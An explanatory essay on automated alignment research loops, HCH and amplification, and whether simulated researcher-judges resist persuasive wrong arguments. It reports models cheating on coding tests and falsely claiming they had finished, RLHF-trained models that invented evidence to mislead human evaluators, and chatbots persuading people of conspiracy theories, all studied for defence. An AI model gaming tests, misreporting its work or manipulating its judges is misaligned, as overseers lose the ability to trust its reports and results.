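# Whether simulated human researchers in automated research loops can resist manipulative arguments

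## Simulated researchers and the research loops they would work in

A simulated researcher is an AI system built to respond to an input, such as a half-finished proof, a table of results or a colleague's draft, roughly as a particular careful human researcher would. People who work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, have considered handing much of their own research to such systems. Many copies would run at once, some doing the research and others acting as judges. A judge is a human, or a model standing in for one, who decides whether to accept an argument or a result.

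People sometimes accept persuasive arguments for false conclusions, and a faithful simulation of a person would presumably do so too. Whether a large group of copies would catch such an argument or spread it depends a good deal on how developers train the copies and organise their work.

### Why simulate a researcher

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that learning to safely build an AI far more capable than people may take a huge amount of difficult work. This work may also have to happen quickly, because AI systems can speed up the development of their own successors. Human researchers are slow and few, so Carlsmith expects them to run out of time if safety work has to wait for them while the rest of AI development does not. He proposes aiming first for AI systems that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least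 as well as top human experts. He argues that building these systems should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, and that they can then help with the remaining work.

That argument applies to any automated researcher. The case for simulating humans in particular also depends on values. Carlsmith discusses whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer, as a source of extra labour that might have human-like values by default. An ordinary AI doing research would have such values only if its developers had already made some progress in instilling them. A simulated researcher is an attempt to get the same benefit by imitating a person's behaviour rather than copying their brain. The hope is that a model that reproduces what a careful person writes will reproduce their care and common sense as well as their skill. It would then approach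 problems as people do and return solutions that people can follow, with fewer surprises.

Simulating human researchers also makes their work easier to check. Carlsmith separates evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. Colleagues rely on both, since they read the paper and usually also have good reason to think its author was trying to get things right, which is harder to establish for an AI. Someone who trusts a particular researcher, and who has compared the simulation with that researcher on many questions, has some reason to trust the simulation's next answer without checking every line. This may be the strongest reason to simulate researchers, but it holds only to the extent that the simulation is accurate, and it assumes that the researcher deserves the same trust on questions much harder than the ones used for the comparison.

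### A tree of copies

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised picture of how copies of one person might together settle a research question too hard for even a careful person to settle alone in an hour. For example, a researcher named Maria might have a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. In effect, she can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end.

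Suppose someone asks Maria whether the new training method in a paper makes a model more honest. She asks one first-level copy whether the paper's test measures honesty, and another whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The first copy asks a second-level copy whether a model could pass the test by guessing what the examiner wants to hear. The second-level copy looks through the test items and answers that it could on about a third of them. The other first-level copy asks how much the results varied between runs and learns that all five showed a similar gain. Maria is told that the gain is real and that the test is a weak measure of honesty. Although neither she nor any of the copies has read the whole paper, she replies that the method reliably raises the score but that the evidence about honesty is thin.

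HCH appeals to theorists because it gives a precise meaning to the vague idea of what a person would conclude after thinking a matter through with almost unlimited help. It is an open question whether such a tree could match the best AI built by other means, and whether the answer at the top would still reflect the person's own judgement after so many copies of her had contributed to it. These two goals conflict to some extent, since a person who is guarded about what to read and believe will stay closer to her own judgement but get less done.

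The full tree is too large for anyone to run. If every copy asks ten questions and the tree stops five levels below Maria, a single answer already takes the work of 111,111 Marias. Amplification and distillation approximate the tree with a feasible amount of computation.

Amplification means building a more capable system by letting a person or model delegate parts of a task to many copies of itself. In the notation of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Amp(M) is a human answering a question with access to a model M. Distillation means training one faster model to imitate the answers of the slower, amplified system. Developers would alternate the two. They begin with a model M₀ that imitates the person working alone, then train M₁ to imitate Amp(M₀), then M₂ to imitate Amp(M₁), and in general

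Mₙ₊₁ ≈ Amp(Mₙ).

After n rounds, the model approximates a tree n levels deep, but each answer now takes about as much compute as one run of one model. If imitation were perfect at every round, the sequence of models would approach HCH. Real imitation is imperfect, and each round builds on the previous round's model.

Paul Christiano, who also coined the name HCH, was describing this alternation of amplification and distillation by 2016. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, later set out a version called iterated amplification. It produces a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones, without an external reward. In algorithmic environments it learned complex behaviour efficiently, which is evidence that the training procedure can work. But algorithmic problems contain little persuasive content, so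 the experiments don't show how the procedure would cope with a misleading argument.

### How a research loop runs

A research loop is a process in which model instances produce research, other instances read and judge it, and whatever the judges accept becomes input for the next round. Results accumulate over the rounds, whereas HCH answers one question and stops.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find out whether it can detect lying in its next model. One instance runs an experiment and writes up the result. Several others read the write-up, perhaps with the code and the earlier work it cites. A judge then decides whether the conclusion follows. If it does, the write-up goes into a shared store of findings, and if not, the judge discards it or sends it back. In the next round, new instances start from the store, citing its findings and borrowing its methods. They may also optimize for a measure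 that an earlier instance proposed.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe such a loop, running across generations of AI systems, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Many instances of Agent N work with human researchers on how to align its successor, Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. Early on, humans choose the questions and weigh the evidence. Later, the agents propose research directions, invent the measures and increasingly put the assessment together. The humans then oversee the work much as a funding body reviews the research it funds, so models would do most of the judging in a mature loop.

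A bad argument can enter such a loop in three ways. The most obvious is through the output of another instance. Among many thousands of write-ups, some will contain flaws that happen to read well, even if nobody intends any harm. The second is through outside material, since instances read papers, web pages, code and data from people who may have been mistaken or may have set out to mislead a model. The third is through the judge's own earlier conclusions, which are easy to overlook because a premise that has passed review is seldom reviewed again. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of agents that devise their own measure of alignment. If the measure has a flaw that nobody spots, the flaw carries over into all later research aimed at scoring well on it.

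In this literature, an attack is an input that reliably makes a judge err or stop cooperating, whether someone designed it or it arose by chance.

### Errors that more copies remove, and errors that they do not

Adding copies of a judge reliably protects a loop only if the copies err independently. Suppose each copy wrongly accepts one flawed argument in five, independently of the others. A majority vote of three copies would lower the error rate from 20% to about 10%, and a vote of eleven would lower it to close to 1%. If all errors were independent, a developer could keep improving reliability by adding as many copies as the budget allowed.

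Now suppose that the judge accepts the same share of flawed arguments because those arguments depend on a statistical point it has never understood. Every copy lacks the same knowledge, so a vote among any number of copies will accept the same arguments as a single copy. This is a systematic error, a mistake that every copy of a judge makes on the same input. Real judges will make both kinds of error. If 5 of the 20 percentage points come from systematic error, voting can bring the rate down towards 5% but no further. Voting also doesn't reveal systematic errors, because copies agree as strongly when they share a mistake as when they are right.

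Systematic error also distorts how a loop combines its findings. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, the risk looks very small, but all ten might rest on one theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all ten were wrong would then be about one in ten million. If they all depend on a theory that has a one-in-five chance of being false, and are wrong whenever it is false, that chance is at least one in five.

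Human research also has this problem, since reviewers share biases and whole fields share assumptions. Instances of a model also share weights (the numbers set by training), training data and training pressures. A laboratory could simulate a varied group of researchers instead of copying one, which should remove the errors peculiar to any single person. It would not remove errors that come from the underlying model or that most researchers make.

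### Imitating a person and pleasing one

Developers can train a simulated researcher in two ways, and the choice affects how many persuasive but wrong arguments a loop will contain. Imitation training uses examples of what the person wrote in many situations and makes the model's output more like them. In approval training, a judge scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. Either method could supply the copies in a tree like Maria's. A copy trained by imitation gives the answer Maria would have given after consulting the other copies, while a copy trained by approval gives the answer she would rate most highly after consulting them.

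A model that imitates human researchers and one trained on Maria's approval may behave much the same where her ratings are accurate, but they differ where her ratings are wrong. A human researcher occasionally writes a proof with a gap that nobody notices, and a good imitator will do so about as often. Approval training, by contrast, searches over many attempts and strengthens whatever raises the score, and a gap that the judge misses does not lower it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect the errors in research by approval-trained models to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They are most concerned about hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one.

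Imitation looks safer in this respect, but it probably makes the model less capable. A model that has to write what a person would write may be unable to use abilities that the person lacks, while a model trained for approval can use any ability that improves its score. Developers who want the strongest possible researcher therefore have an ongoing reason to move away from imitation.

### How far this already exists

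Parts of such loops are already running. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). "Led" means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR's outside evaluation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also found that humans were in control and used models largely as research assistants. It found some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

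The models doing this work are only partly simulated humans. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers first train a model to predict a very large body of data, then use methods such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to draw out particular abilities. The first stage is a kind of imitation, though the model imitates many writers rather than one careful researcher. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages, and that the prediction stage has improved again since.

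AI models can behave quite unlike a conscientious person at work. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely stated in 29% of samples that it had finished.

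## The case that simulated judgement inherits human weaknesses and loops make them worse

A simulated researcher that behaved like a conscientious person would not cheat on tests or claim to have finished work it had not done. But like conscientious people, it would still sometimes believe a good argument for a false conclusion. People who are pessimistic about research loops think this weakness is more serious than it looks, because adding copies of the simulated researcher as judges does not reduce it, and a process that keeps whatever the judges approve will tend to collect the arguments that exploit it.

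### What a good imitator copies

Paul Christiano, who is more hopeful about amplification than many of its critics, still expects any particular version of human judgement to behave surprisingly badly on many inputs, whether because of trickery, threats or a fault in the interface through which the person answers. Inputs that make a human behave badly would also make a competent imitator of that human behave badly. Better imitation does not solve this. If Maria would miss a subtle error in the fourth step of a statistical argument, a perfect copy of her would miss it too, and an imperfect copy may miss it and add errors of its own.

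Christiano distinguishes this weakness from ordinary unreliability. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to do harm, and he thinks a large group of his copies could probably cope with one such member. A clever argument for sabotaging the group's work is more dangerous because it would mislead every copy that saw it, leaving nobody to correct them.

Christiano also worries about "unreasonably compelling" arguments, which convince a reader without being good evidence for their conclusion. Such an argument need not call for sabotage. He is concerned about arguments from systems more capable than people, since he thinks hearing other people's arguments usually makes a careful person's beliefs more accurate. He proposes breaking the more capable systems' arguments into pieces small enough to handle safely.

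A model that imitates a human researcher plausibly inherits her weaknesses, but this is not certain. The model learns from examples, and few of them will show a careful researcher being fooled, so it might pick up her usual competence without all of her blind spots. But people's blind spots often come from the habits that make them competent, such as trusting a familiar method or checking less closely once the first few steps have held up. A model that had learned those habits would presumably fail in many of the same places.

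### Adversarial examples for people

In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued more broadly that there is no reason to expect human values to be free of two problems found in machine-learning systems. The first is adversarial examples, which are inputs that look unremarkable but make a system fail badly. For example, a classifier may confidently label a photograph of a bus as an ostrich after changes too slight for a person to notice. The second is distributional shift, where systems tend to fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. Dai also thought that explicit reasoning probably had its own adversarial examples, in the form of arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

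The comparison lowered his trust in people. He had thought human judgement was generally sound, with rare failures like software bugs. He came to think that people probably behave sensibly only within a small, poorly defined region of possible inputs, and often behave badly outside it.

An AI could push people out of that region without anyone intending harm. Dai pointed out that a system sincerely trying to find out what people want could in effect be searching for inputs on which their judgement fails. Someone might ask it for help with a moral question and receive a convincing argument for the wrong answer. Dai also thought that deliberate attackers had an advantage over defenders. An attacker can check whether the target now holds the desired belief, so a model can learn manipulation by trial and error. Defenders have to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and their success is much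 harder to measure.

One AI safety researcher replied that people can often notice when something is wrong. Their explicit reasoning and some sense of what they do and do not know should help them detect an adversarial example. The researcher also observed that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in, while image classifiers fail on pictures close to their training data. This is a serious reply, and it also applies to simulations. If a chain of plausible steps concluded that Maria should delete her colleagues' results, she would start to doubt the steps. A faithful simulation of her should inherit that suspicion along with her weaknesses.

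Dai accepted that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. He thought this check might protect people from one another much of the time but doubted that it would withstand a more powerful search for weaknesses. Intuition and reasoning can both be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and sometimes a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults might be examples of people exploiting such failures.

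Another participant trusted gut feeling more, because it might stop someone whose grand theory of society called for mass killing. Dai replied that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience. He asked whether anyone should trust them to decide whether to shut down a computer game in which apparently sentient creatures had evolved by accident.

Distrust of strange conclusions also helps little with ordinary questions, where a false answer may look no stranger than a true one. Most of the decisions in a research loop are ordinary, such as whether a measure is valid or whether a result on a small model carries over to a larger one.

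Dai thought it plausible that people's explicit reasoning would eventually converge on correct judgements, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. He expected many errors along the way, and thought that perhaps only a small fraction of people would get there. Simulated researchers could have plenty of time, but their colleagues would be copies of themselves or other simulations built on the same model, and might be fooled by the same arguments. Adversarial examples tend to transfer even between image classifiers with different architectures, and combining several classifiers mostly doesn't help.

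Someone else asked how a person's values could be mistaken when there seems to be no outside standard for them. This is less of a problem for research, where a test either measures honesty or it doesn't. Christiano has also suggested a criterion that needs no outside standard. It counts someone as having evaluated an argument incorrectly if they would not think they should have been persuaded once they fully understood how it happened.

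Christiano agreed with Dai that some inputs make people behave badly. He thought the possible solutions were quite different from those for security flaws in machine learning, and he described their disagreement over priorities as mild and quantitative. The danger to a loop depends on how rare these inputs are and how hard the loop searches for them. Pessimists think loops search much harder than they appear to.

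### Why a search for approval finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose that one in every 10,000 answers a model writes is wrong but so well put that Maria would rate it above any correct answer. If the model writes ten answers and she receives the one she would rate highest, the chance that it is one of these wrong answers is about 0.1%. If the model writes 10,000 answers, the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is nearly 100%. Maria's judgement is the same in each case, but she is more likely to receive an answer she misjudges when the model searches through more of them.

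Approval training is a search of this kind, which is one reason to prefer imitation. But the judges in a loop also select which write-ups to pass on, so later rounds contain whatever the judges liked, even if every author was an honest imitator who never tried to please anyone.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A loop starts with 1,000 arguments, of which 100 are right, 891 are plainly wrong and 9 are persuasive but wrong. In every round the judge accepts 80% of the right arguments, 5% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the persuasive but wrong ones. Only accepted arguments go on to the next round.

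| Stage | Right | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Persuasive share of errors | Errors as share of all remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 891 | 9 | 1% | 90% |
| After round 1 | 80 | 44.6 | 8.1 | 15% | 40% |
| After round 2 | 64 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 77% | 13% |
| After round 3 | 51 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 98% | 12% |
| After round 10 | 11 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 100% | 23% |

This judge is fairly good. In the first round it accepts 80% of the right arguments and only about 6% of the wrong ones, and three rounds of review reduce errors from 90% of the pool to 12%. Almost all the errors that remain, however, are of the kind that this judge cannot see. From then on, further review makes the pool worse. After n rounds, the ratio of persuasive but wrong arguments to right ones is

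0.09 × (0.9 / 0.8)ⁿ,

which grows by an eighth every round. By round ten, persuasive but wrong arguments make up 23% of everything accepted.

The judge accepts 13% of the arguments in the first round, 55% in the second and 79% in the third. An outside observer might find this rise reassuring, since it could easily look like a field settling on sound results.

The growth after round three depends on the judge accepting persuasive but wrong arguments more often than right ones. If it accepted both 80% of the time, the persuasive wrong arguments would level off at about 8% of the pool. If it accepted them only 70% of the time, they would fall to about 2% by round ten. Real judges may not accept any class of wrong arguments more often than right ones, but there are reasons to expect that they accept a small class of them more often. Honest results often come with caveats and untidy data, while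 the author of a wrong argument, or the process that produced it, may have had more freedom to make it neat.

The example also assumes that each review is independent. If every copy of the judge made the same decision about the same argument, the second round would accept everything the first had accepted. Persuasive arguments would then stay at 15% of the errors, but errors of all kinds would stay at 40% of the pool. Real copies would probably agree on some arguments and differ on others.

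The loop also produces no new evidence between rounds. Nobody repeats an experiment, and the judge never learns from its mistakes. If each round included a test that caught half of all wrong arguments, however well written, fewer than one of the nine persuasive arguments would remain after three rounds, alongside the same 51 right ones.

Finally, the example starts with a fixed number of persuasive errors. Authors trained for approval would probably produce more of them, as Bowkis and colleagues expect. If there were 27 at the start instead of 9, they would make up more than a quarter of the pool after three rounds.

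### What approval training did to human evaluators

If the selection argument is right, training a model for approval will make its wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human evaluators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of approval training, developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train the language model to score well on it. Wen and colleagues used ordinary training methods and looked for unintended misleading behaviour, whereas several earlier experiments had produced misleading models on purpose, for instance by instructing them to deceive.

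In one task, a model read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether what people approved was correct. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

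The researchers trained the reward model for the questions either on ratings of arguments from this task or on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

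| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. After the model was trained, the readers in the first case misjudged more than half of the answers, which is worse than chance. They used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort does not explain the worse results.

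After training, the models were better at defending wrong answers. Before training, a model might start out arguing for one option and end up arguing for the other, which readers noticed. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, invented statistics made a false answer look authoritative. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and some of its incorrect programs passed all of them.

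Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is probably the study's best evidence for the selection argument, because it suggests that the problem came from flaws in the judge, not from reinforcement learning in general.

The misleading behaviour was also hard to detect with a probe, a method that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these models.

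The time limits make it hard to apply these figures to a research loop. A simulated researcher could spend the equivalent of days on a passage that these readers had for three minutes, and would surely catch some of what they missed. It would still make mistakes that come from missing knowledge, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the readers' errors were of that kind.

According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a later study in *Science* found a related effect in chatbots, which were less accurate when they tried harder to persuade. Selecting for persuasiveness would likely reduce accuracy, since a false claim can be more persuasive than a true one.

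Anthropic has also studied people whose work is closer to that of a research judge. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news article in Russian, reports that fifty professional analysts worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme raised productivity. They made four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity and how to weight the data, each with two defensible options. A coin toss determined which option the agent favoured. The researchers told the agents to argue persuasively without distorting the data, and to concede if the evidence favoured the other option.

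The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. When the agent opposed a view they already held, they switched in 60% of cases, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. About 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one written justification, but only 15% openly acknowledged this. The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. About 54% supported expanding the programme when the agent favoured this and 36% when it did not, perhaps because by then the analysts had a calculated result and a threshold to compare it with.

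These analysts were not necessarily making mistakes, since both options were reasonable, and the researchers had made the agents' preferences stronger than usual. In a loop, it would be more worrying if every judge worked with a model that had the same preferences. A whole body of research could then lean the same way on many small choices, even if each looked sound to its reviewer.

### How far AI can move people

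Experiments on political persuasion are much larger, and they show how much a model's arguments can sway people in general. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI or a human who tried to change their minds. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and competed for cash prizes.

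The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over a neutral chat, compared with about 7 pence for a canvasser.

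The AI seems to have won largely by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims a persuader made barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

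Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why a large number of claims is persuasive, and how much of this a simulated judge would inherit depends on the reason. A simulation with more time should do better if people lack the time to check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. But if people treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, a faithful simulation would probably do so too, however long it had.

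Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on people's attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those the researchers could survey again. This fading would do little to protect a loop, because a judge decides soon after reading and an accepted result goes straight into the shared store.

Persuasion was much weaker in a more natural setting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

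Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up in the real world.

This result is more reassuring for elections than for research loops, because most people can ignore a political argument or change the subject, whereas a judge has to read arguments from start to finish and decide whether they succeed. This makes a judge's situation closer to the single open conversation than to the eight weeks of passing remarks. But a judge should also be more careful than someone chatting about economic policy, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often a judge would go wrong.

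Warning people that a chatbot intends to persuade them seems to reduce its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 60 British policy issues that had shown strong persuasion effects in earlier research. It reduced the chatbot's influence on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. Developers could easily give simulated judges a similar warning. But a warning that makes a judge doubt everything would also lead it to reject more of the right arguments, and the result in the worked example depends on the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong arguments.

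### Persuading people of falsehoods

Evidence that AI can change minds does not yet show that it can make people believe false things. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. A judge should change its mind when it hears good reasons. Most of the political questions in these experiments also have no agreed right answer, so a shift in opinion does not show that anyone made a mistake.

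Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on falsehoods more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking system classified 91% of these theories as false. The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results.

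On average, the false side was about as persuasive as the true one. This counts against the hope that people will naturally see through false arguments, but it doesn't support the idea that false arguments generally do better. True arguments produced large shifts more often in the first study, where 16% of people moved at least 40 points after hearing the case against their theory, compared with 7% after hearing the case for it. The worked example requires only a few unusually convincing false arguments, even if false arguments do no better on average. This experiment offers no sign of such arguments, at least among those a model writes when simply asked to persuade.

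An instruction to use only accurate information reduced the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left the effect of arguing against one roughly unchanged. Only 6% of the claims made for the theories in that study were clearly false, so people moved towards mostly false conclusions because of statements that were mostly not false. The remaining effect matters for research loops because a judge who checked each statement separately could miss what was wrong with the argument as a whole.

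Costello and colleagues also found that the damage was reversible. At the end of the first study, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory talked to another instance of the model, which told them that the first instance had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. The researchers knew whom the model had misled because they had told it to argue for the theory. A research loop would have to identify which of its accepted findings needed correcting.

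## The case for breaking arguments into small pieces

Paul Christiano's main answer to persuasive but wrong arguments is to keep every copy of the judge from reading one in full. A large group of copies would evaluate the argument together, each handling a piece too small to mislead anyone. He calls the aim security amplification, meaning that the group should be harder to attack than any single copy. If it worked, it would protect a research loop even from attacks that nobody had thought of, including attacks by an author far more capable than the judge.

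### What the group has to achieve

Christiano first described security amplification in 2016. He measures a judge's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the judge behave badly, rather than by how many such inputs exist, because an input that would take exponentially long to find will not turn up in practice. Security amplification builds a more secure group, A⁺, out of copies of a judge A. Distilling the group produces a single model, and copies of that model form the group in the next round.

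Each round has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. If finding an attack on a single copy takes one day of work and every round doubles the work, finding one after 30 rounds takes about three million years, compared with 31 days if every round only adds a day.

Security amplification needs a fairly secure judge to start with, since a group can't do much if its members fail on ordinary inputs. Christiano thinks humans are secure enough because other humans can't reliably exploit them. The method removes only the weaknesses that came from the human. Training might add new ones, such as failing on a strange string of characters that a person would ignore, and developers would have to deal with those separately.

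The way the group works must also protect the copies from weaknesses they don't know they have, without their discovering what the attack is. Given unlimited time, they might work out what fools them and guard against it, but the attacker may be smarter than they are.

### How meta-execution works

Christiano proposed a procedure called meta-execution. It stores the input as a tree of messages, each a short text with pointers to other messages or to copies who can answer questions. A copy sees the text and the pointers but not what the pointers lead to. It can look at another part of the tree, create a new copy, ask a copy a question, or finish by replying to whoever asked.

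Suppose Maria's copies are evaluating an argument that a new training method makes models more honest. The first copy sees only "Does argument [1] support conclusion [2]?" It asks for a list of the argument's steps and receives three pointers, one to each step. It then gives each step to a different copy. One of these copies sees "Does claim [3] follow from claim [4]?" and asks what form the two claims take. It learns that [4] has the form "[a measure] rose after [a change]" and [3] has the form "[the change] improved [the thing measured]". It can then ask whether the measure tracks the thing measured, and whether anything else changed at the same time. It never learns that the argument is about honesty. Far down the tree of questions, other copies look at a few words of the original text and answer questions about what those words mean.

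The system keeps a snapshot of the simulated researcher from before each message arrives, so a copy that has read something harmful doesn't have to take part in the next conversation. Each question also uses part of a fixed budget of operations, which keeps the tree of questions from growing forever.

In the HCH tree described earlier, Maria's copies did not read the whole paper either, but each could read as much as it had time for. William Saunders, later a machine-learning engineer at the research organisation Ought, called this high-bandwidth oversight. The judge has between 15 minutes and a day to study whatever it likes. In low-bandwidth oversight, each copy may see only very small pieces, drawn from a fixed, finite set of possible inputs. This limit covers both the original question and the replies it receives, though it can pass on material it has not looked at. An attack that needs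 a paragraph to work would then never reach anyone, and a copy that had gone wrong could not send such a paragraph to the others.

What each copy reads depends partly on the outside input and partly on the other copies, who try to put everything into a form they can handle safely. Christiano hopes an attacker who controls the input will have to do a lot of extra work to overcome these efforts.

### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

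Christiano tested the idea on three imagined weaknesses. In one, the judge fails whenever it reads, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a message contains the phrase, a group of copies of the judge can split the message into words and give each word to a different copy. Other copies then combine their answers into a statement that someone is not doing a certain activity, without any copy seeing the words in order.

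The copies also write messages, and one of them might produce the phrase by accident. Christiano suggests that they vary their wording at random, so that an attacker cannot steer them towards one unusual phrase. Accidents would still happen occasionally, but a group can cope with one failing member if the others work properly. He accepts that the method would not help a judge that failed on a common phrase such as "one more".

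Splitting every message into words may be less work than it sounds, because the task can be divided between rounds of amplification. One round can split messages into sentences, and another can split sentences into words.

Splitting up words doesn't protect against an unreasonably compelling argument, because someone still has to decide whether the conclusion follows. The copies also have to break up the evaluation. They ask whether claim x follows from claims a and b, and how to answer questions of that kind, instead of reading a whole argument and noticing whether it feels right. Christiano believes that people can find procedures that are at least slightly more abstract than direct intuition, and more accurate. He regards this as a question for experiments.

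The remaining case is a judgement that people can't break down at all. Someone may answer a twenty-second question immediately and be unable to say where the answer came from. Most such answers may be right, but an attacker could build an argument around one that is wrong. Christiano suggests asking the question in many randomly varied forms, looking for reasons intuition might be unreliable on that subject, and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among several.

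Varying the question would remove errors that depend on its wording, but some bad intuitions survive any rewording. Suppose that one model in 100 is deceptive, and that a test flags 90% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones. Of 1,000 models, 10 are deceptive and the test flags 9 of them, but it also flags 99 of the 990 honest models. Only about 8% of the flagged models are therefore deceptive, although many people would feel that a flagged model is probably deceptive, however the question is put. A group that broke the problem into these counts would get it right even if every member had the wrong intuition about the whole. But the group needs to know that counting is the right method, and it may not know this for less familiar problems.

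### An argument that survives every inspection

Suppose an argument convinces Maria, and she then looks at a summary of how she evaluated it. Christiano thinks that if something has gone wrong, either one of the steps was misleading or the steps were fine but the summary was misleading about whether together they support the conclusion. If a step was misleading, the group can break it up further.

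The second possibility could repeat itself if an attacker constructed an argument that convinces Maria, as does a summary of the argument, a summary of how she judged that summary, and so on. Christiano calls this a fixed point. If such an argument existed, further rounds of security amplification would not protect against it, and attacking the group would never be harder than finding the argument.

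He found it very hard to think of a plausible example. He also wasn't sure such an argument should be called an attack, since someone who fully understood why it had convinced her would still think she had been right to accept it.

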